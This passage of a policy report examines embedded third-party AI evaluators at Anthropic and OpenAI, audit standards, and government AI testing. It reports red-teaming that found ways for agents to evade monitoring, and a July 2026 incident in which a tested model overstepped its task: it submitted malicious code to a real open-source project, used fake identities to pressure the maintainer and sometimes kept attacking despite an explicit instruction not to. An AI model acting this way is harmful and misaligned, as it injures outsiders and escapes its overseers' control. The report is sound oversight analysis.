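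4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord created no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign the accord.

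The third layer is the most important for outsiders, and the accord leaves most of it to the companies. Each company can choose its own evaluator and decide how much to show it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors. The evaluator reports to the board committee, so officials might not learn of an alarming report unless the company or the evaluator told them.

Four of the signatories had already tried something similar. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

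### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic was the first to put its promise into practice. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members received company hardware and a place to work. They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

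METR publishes its own risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR may disclose that Anthropic has required redactions and whether METR's conclusions depend on the redacted material.

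METR used that right in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see roughly where the gaps were. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and has a separate arrangement with Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture sells AI consulting, so its business interests would need closer checking than those of a nonprofit that takes no fee. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose experience in July gives it an interest in how developers contain their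 models.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator has its own task, and some of the terms differ considerably. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on the OpenAI passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | Task and length | What it can publish |
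|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training runs | Lessons and findings as the work progresses; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
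| METR | It looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second test of OpenAI's monitors may follow | Its own conclusions, subject to OpenAI's right to redact confidential information |
| Transluce | Staff spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One report, with possible redactions and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

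Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve participating staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings.

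The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness, because those are the models governments know least about. Transluce will have access to at least one, but can't tell the public or a regulator reading its report what it finds.

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff switched off a monitor during a training run because it gave too many false alarms. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report.

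OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is sensible when an evaluator finds a way around a monitor that an agent or a thief could exploit. It is much harder to justify when an evaluator finds that the company broke its own safety policy, because publishing that would not help anyone evade safeguards.

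Goodfire seems closest to a contractor, as Mowshowitz notes. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer fix its training is different from checking the developer on the public's behalf.

Several researchers complained that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships, and said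 assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

The critics seem right about the promise, since Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, so the pilot may prove to be a first step.

Even short visits have been productive. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and, according to METR, discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by two researchers from METR and Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. A government that tested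 only the finished model could not have discovered that omission. OpenAI now monitors every such run.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

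The two sides disagree about METR's role in the dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both statements could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator might still share something the company had forbidden. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had.

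The dismissals' effect on other staff may matter more than who was right. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But if someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore couldn't discuss a serious worry with the team without OpenAI knowing, and OpenAI had dismissed three of the engineer's colleagues a few weeks earlier.

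One advantage of a clear list is that employees on it know they may speak. Korbak's account suggests that the earlier rules were less clear. Protecting employees who speak to an evaluator in good faith would be even better, but the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 do not do this.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. Their daily work is similar in that both sit among the company's staff, see internal records and learn enough about the company to ask better questions than a visitor would.

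A bank examiner's legal position is very different from a private evaluator's. Under American law, an examiner of a national bank can look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiner works for a public agency, which can order the bank to change its practices. A bank can't choose its examiner, limit the examination to seven questions or end it because the findings are embarrassing. National banks pay for their supervision, but through compulsory fees to the agency.

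Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

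Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record suggests more independence than Gyges allows. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. It criticised the small sample and wording of a survey of Anthropic staff, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on its own tests and other evidence that appeared after the model's release.

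Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later, so such criticism doesn't seem to end the relationship. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The relationship would face a harder test if METR found an important model too dangerous to use, because Anthropic would have much more to lose by acting on that finding.

METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, whose reports are normally confidential. It can publish its conclusions and warn readers when the company has removed the evidence. A government with legal powers could follow up on such a warning. For example, if METR reported that a finding about a model on the EU market rested on redacted test results, the European Commission would know which records to request.

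### What a rigorous audit would require

Brundage and colleagues set a much higher standard for a frontier AI audit than any of these arrangements meets. Several of their many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so the paper partly describes work their organisations hope to do, but it is also fairly demanding of auditors.

An auditor would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which leaves out most of the other risks. The auditor would also see records of how the company allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. These could show, for example, whether managers had overruled a warning from their own safety team.

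Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming that a company did well on its preferred tests. METR comes fairly close to this in its work on OpenAI's training run, where it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce mainly reviews tests that OpenAI selected, but it can also use some of its own.

To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between an audit role and the industry, in either direction. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Each evaluator now negotiates separately, so a developer can offer the next one worse terms. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions under a published standard, AEF-1, which makes comparison easier.

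Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report without redactions. OpenAI's board committee will get an unredacted report from Transluce, but no government has a right to it. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

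The standards may be the hardest part. Writing in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) against talking of "auditing" too soon. Companies rarely make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass the test.

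An accountant's opinion is useful to people who never see the books because they know which rules the accountant applied. METR has no such rules, so its readers depend much more on the evidence. When a developer redacts most of that evidence, other researchers also lose material they need to develop the missing standards.

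## What regulators must do in return for access

A government that tests a frontier model may hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and perhaps a version of the model that will help with almost any request. Fairly clear laws cover how officials must treat the secrets, but there are far fewer rules for how they run the tests. In July 2026, a model being tested by the British government attacked people who had no part in the test.

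### Keeping secrets

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose confidential business information they learn at work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face a fine or up to a year in prison, and lose their jobs. The Act covers a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", and applies to what officials learn from their own examinations as well as from documents. It probably covers the abilities of an unreleased model.

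Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government. The exemption generally doesn't cover records the agency wrote itself, except where they repeat information a company supplied. If no other exemption applied, CAISI would therefore have to release its own test scores on request, and doing so would not be a crime because the law required it.

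| Law | What it protects | What the authority may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Confidential business information that federal staff learn at work | Publish with the developer's consent, or where a statute or valid regulation authorises it |
| Exemption 4 | Confidential commercial information from outside the government | Release the parts of a record that are not confidential; answer Congress, which the exemptions do not bind |
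| SB 53's public-records exemption | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports | Publish anonymised totals; pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government |
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests | Issue warnings; exchange information within the EU; share it with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |

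SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to limit internal-use reports to staff who need to know. Under the stricter Article 78, an authority may request only strictly necessary data, and must protect it from hackers and delete it once it is no longer needed. The deletion rule protects developers, but it could hamper later investigations. After the July incident, AISI rechecked its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, which it could not have done if it had deleted its records.

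None of these laws requires complete silence. An agency could ask developers to agree in advance to let it publish headline results once a model is on sale and its existence is no longer secret.

### Where the model stays and who can reach it

The safest place for a model's weights is usually wherever they already are, because every extra copy is another one to steal. But if testers work on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to watch them and learn the test questions. Each of the usual protections has a similar drawback:

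| Measure | Risk it reduces | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's systems | Theft of weights from the government | The developer may see the tests or limit them |
| Testing at a secure government site | Leaks of classified questions and results | A second copy of the model, if the weights move |
| Limited, temporary accounts | Damage from a careless tester or a stolen password | Delay when a tester needs something unexpected |
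| Logging | Undetected copying or misuse | Logs reveal a misuse only after it starts, and contain secrets themselves |
| Staff vetting | Spying and deliberate leaks | Slower hiring and a smaller pool of specialists |

Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Vetting and logging matter more against this than keeping the weights on the developer's servers, because the evaluator only needs to use the model. They also suggest splitting sensitive tasks between people so that, for example, no one can both approve a file export and carry it out.

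Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that can run a test without revealing either side's secrets to the other, might eventually remove some of these drawbacks. For now, they need everyone involved to be online at the same time and are too inefficient for routine use on very large models.

Limiting access doesn't have to stop a joint investigation. When AISI and Anthropic studied the July incident, a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group worked from redacted ones.

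### The July 2026 test

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, where each model had to find a protected piece of data. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 runs.

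In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The behaviour began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28 because unusual data was leaving its systems, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

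Some of the causes were AISI's mistakes. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. AISI had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

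Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation and adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

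The researchers concluded that the evidence fits "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers also keep such files. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers put the instruction in the model's summary of its earlier work, and a model might obey an instruction from its user more reliably. But six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

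Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's intended scope in ways that "impacted real people and organizations". Anthropic had a motive to blame AISI's design of the test, and AISI had a motive to blame Anthropic's training of the model. But AISI admitted its own mistakes and Anthropic did not deny what its model had done, which makes their accounts more believable. AISI also agreed to give METR the transcripts for an independent review.

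AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of them by October 1, after tightening its controls on internet access, adding monitoring during runs and reviewing how it designs its tests. Its new principle is that a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected" (AISI, 2026).

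In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises testers to limit what a model can reach, use credentials that expire quickly, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and never rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The three attacks that went ahead despite an instruction not to attack are a good reason to follow this advice.

The pause lasted about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested the model before release, but presumably didn't run its riskiest cyber tests. If a law set a fixed review period, an accident like this could use up the whole period.

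The July test also exposed a gap in the reporting laws. California, New York and the EU require developers to report certain incidents, but they do not require the same of a government tester whose experiment goes wrong. AISI chose to publish its account within a week. Another agency might not, particularly one under orders to limit its publications, as CAISI reportedly was at the time.

### Staff and budgets

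CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. In 2025, AISI reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had about 140 staff in mid-2026, according to Pisonero Hernández, and about 40 of them seem to work on AI safety.

A rough calculation shows how much staff time this allows for each model. CAISI's current headcount isn't public, but it can afford 30 people if it spends a quarter of its budget on computing and each employee costs $250,000 a year. The calculation also assumes that staff at all three bodies work 44 weeks a year and spend half their time on evaluations.

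| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant staff | 30 (assumed) | 100 | 40 |
| Models a year | 24 | 15 | 30 (assumed) |
| Staff time per model | 28 person-weeks | 147 person-weeks | 29 person-weeks |

CAISI's rate of 24 models a year is based on its pace up to May 2026, and AISI's rate of 15 is based on the 30 or so models it tested in its first two years. The AI Office has not yet formally demanded access to a model, so its figure is what it could spend if it examined 30. All three estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The calculation also leaves out the help that NIST says CAISI gets from specialists at other agencies.

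Twenty-eight person-weeks is roughly five or six people for five weeks. That is enough to run existing tests properly and look into odd results, but not to build many new tests. If AISI had ten people working for five months on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, the project took about 220 person-weeks. A project that size would take a third of CAISI's evaluation time for the year.

Money isn't the only constraint. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has recruited very good specialists despite paying less than industry, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. CAISI may lose three senior officials, a tenth of its staff of 30. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move them to the White House because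 of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

### Fair treatment

Developers' procedural rights are strongest in the EU. The Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Commission to hear a company before taking a decision against it and to give reasons, and the Commission's procedural rules for AI set out the details. EU law also requires the Commission to treat similar cases alike. In California, only a court can impose a penalty under SB 53, so a developer can argue its side before it has to pay.

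Developers have much less protection under American export controls. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies for acting without good reasons. A developer that receives a letter like the one Anthropic got in June can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but those cases are harder to win.

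CAISI and AISI issue no orders, so they owe developers little formal procedure. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". But a published finding can damage a company. AISI named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its report on the July test. It did not name the other five models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic and OpenAI had helped AISI by letting it switch off their filters. A developer that had refused to take part would have avoided the bad headlines. AISI was right to publish, but if cooperation regularly brings worse publicity than refusal, developers have a reason to refuse.

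Equal treatment is hardest to check under the June executive order, because the NSA both sets the classified threshold and decides which models exceed it, and the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish such criteria, and that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards while the agencies keep the final decision. It argues that these centres have no stake in the result because they don't depend on developers' money. But they do depend on government money, and the NSA sponsors one of the four centres the Federation names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better check on the NSA.

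None of these authorities has a general duty to act on an alarming finding. The Commission may restrict a dangerous model but doesn't have to, while AISI can only warn people. A strict duty to intervene would probably make developers less willing to volunteer their models. Requiring officials to record what they decided and why would take very little work, and it would let Congress or Parliament check the decision later.

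Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because so few people can do this work. CAISI, for instance, has hired former OpenAI and Anthropic employees. US law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that would affect their own finances, including when they own shares in a developer or are negotiating a job with one. Ethics rules also normally bar new officials for a year from working on matters involving a former employer.

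The rules are weaker after an official leaves. A former CAISI evaluator is permanently barred from representing a developer before the government on a specific matter the evaluator worked on, but can generally join that developer and help it prepare for the next test. The Trade Secrets Act seems to apply only to current officials, although ordinary trade-secret law still protects the developers whose models the evaluator examined. The Commission can forbid former officials from taking some jobs for two years after they leave, and British civil servants may need permission to take a new job for up to two years.

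Long bans on joining a developer would make it even harder to hire people who could earn more elsewhere. A government could instead pay departing evaluators to wait six months before taking such a job. If three people left CAISI each year, this would cost about $375,000, or a little under 4% of its budget.
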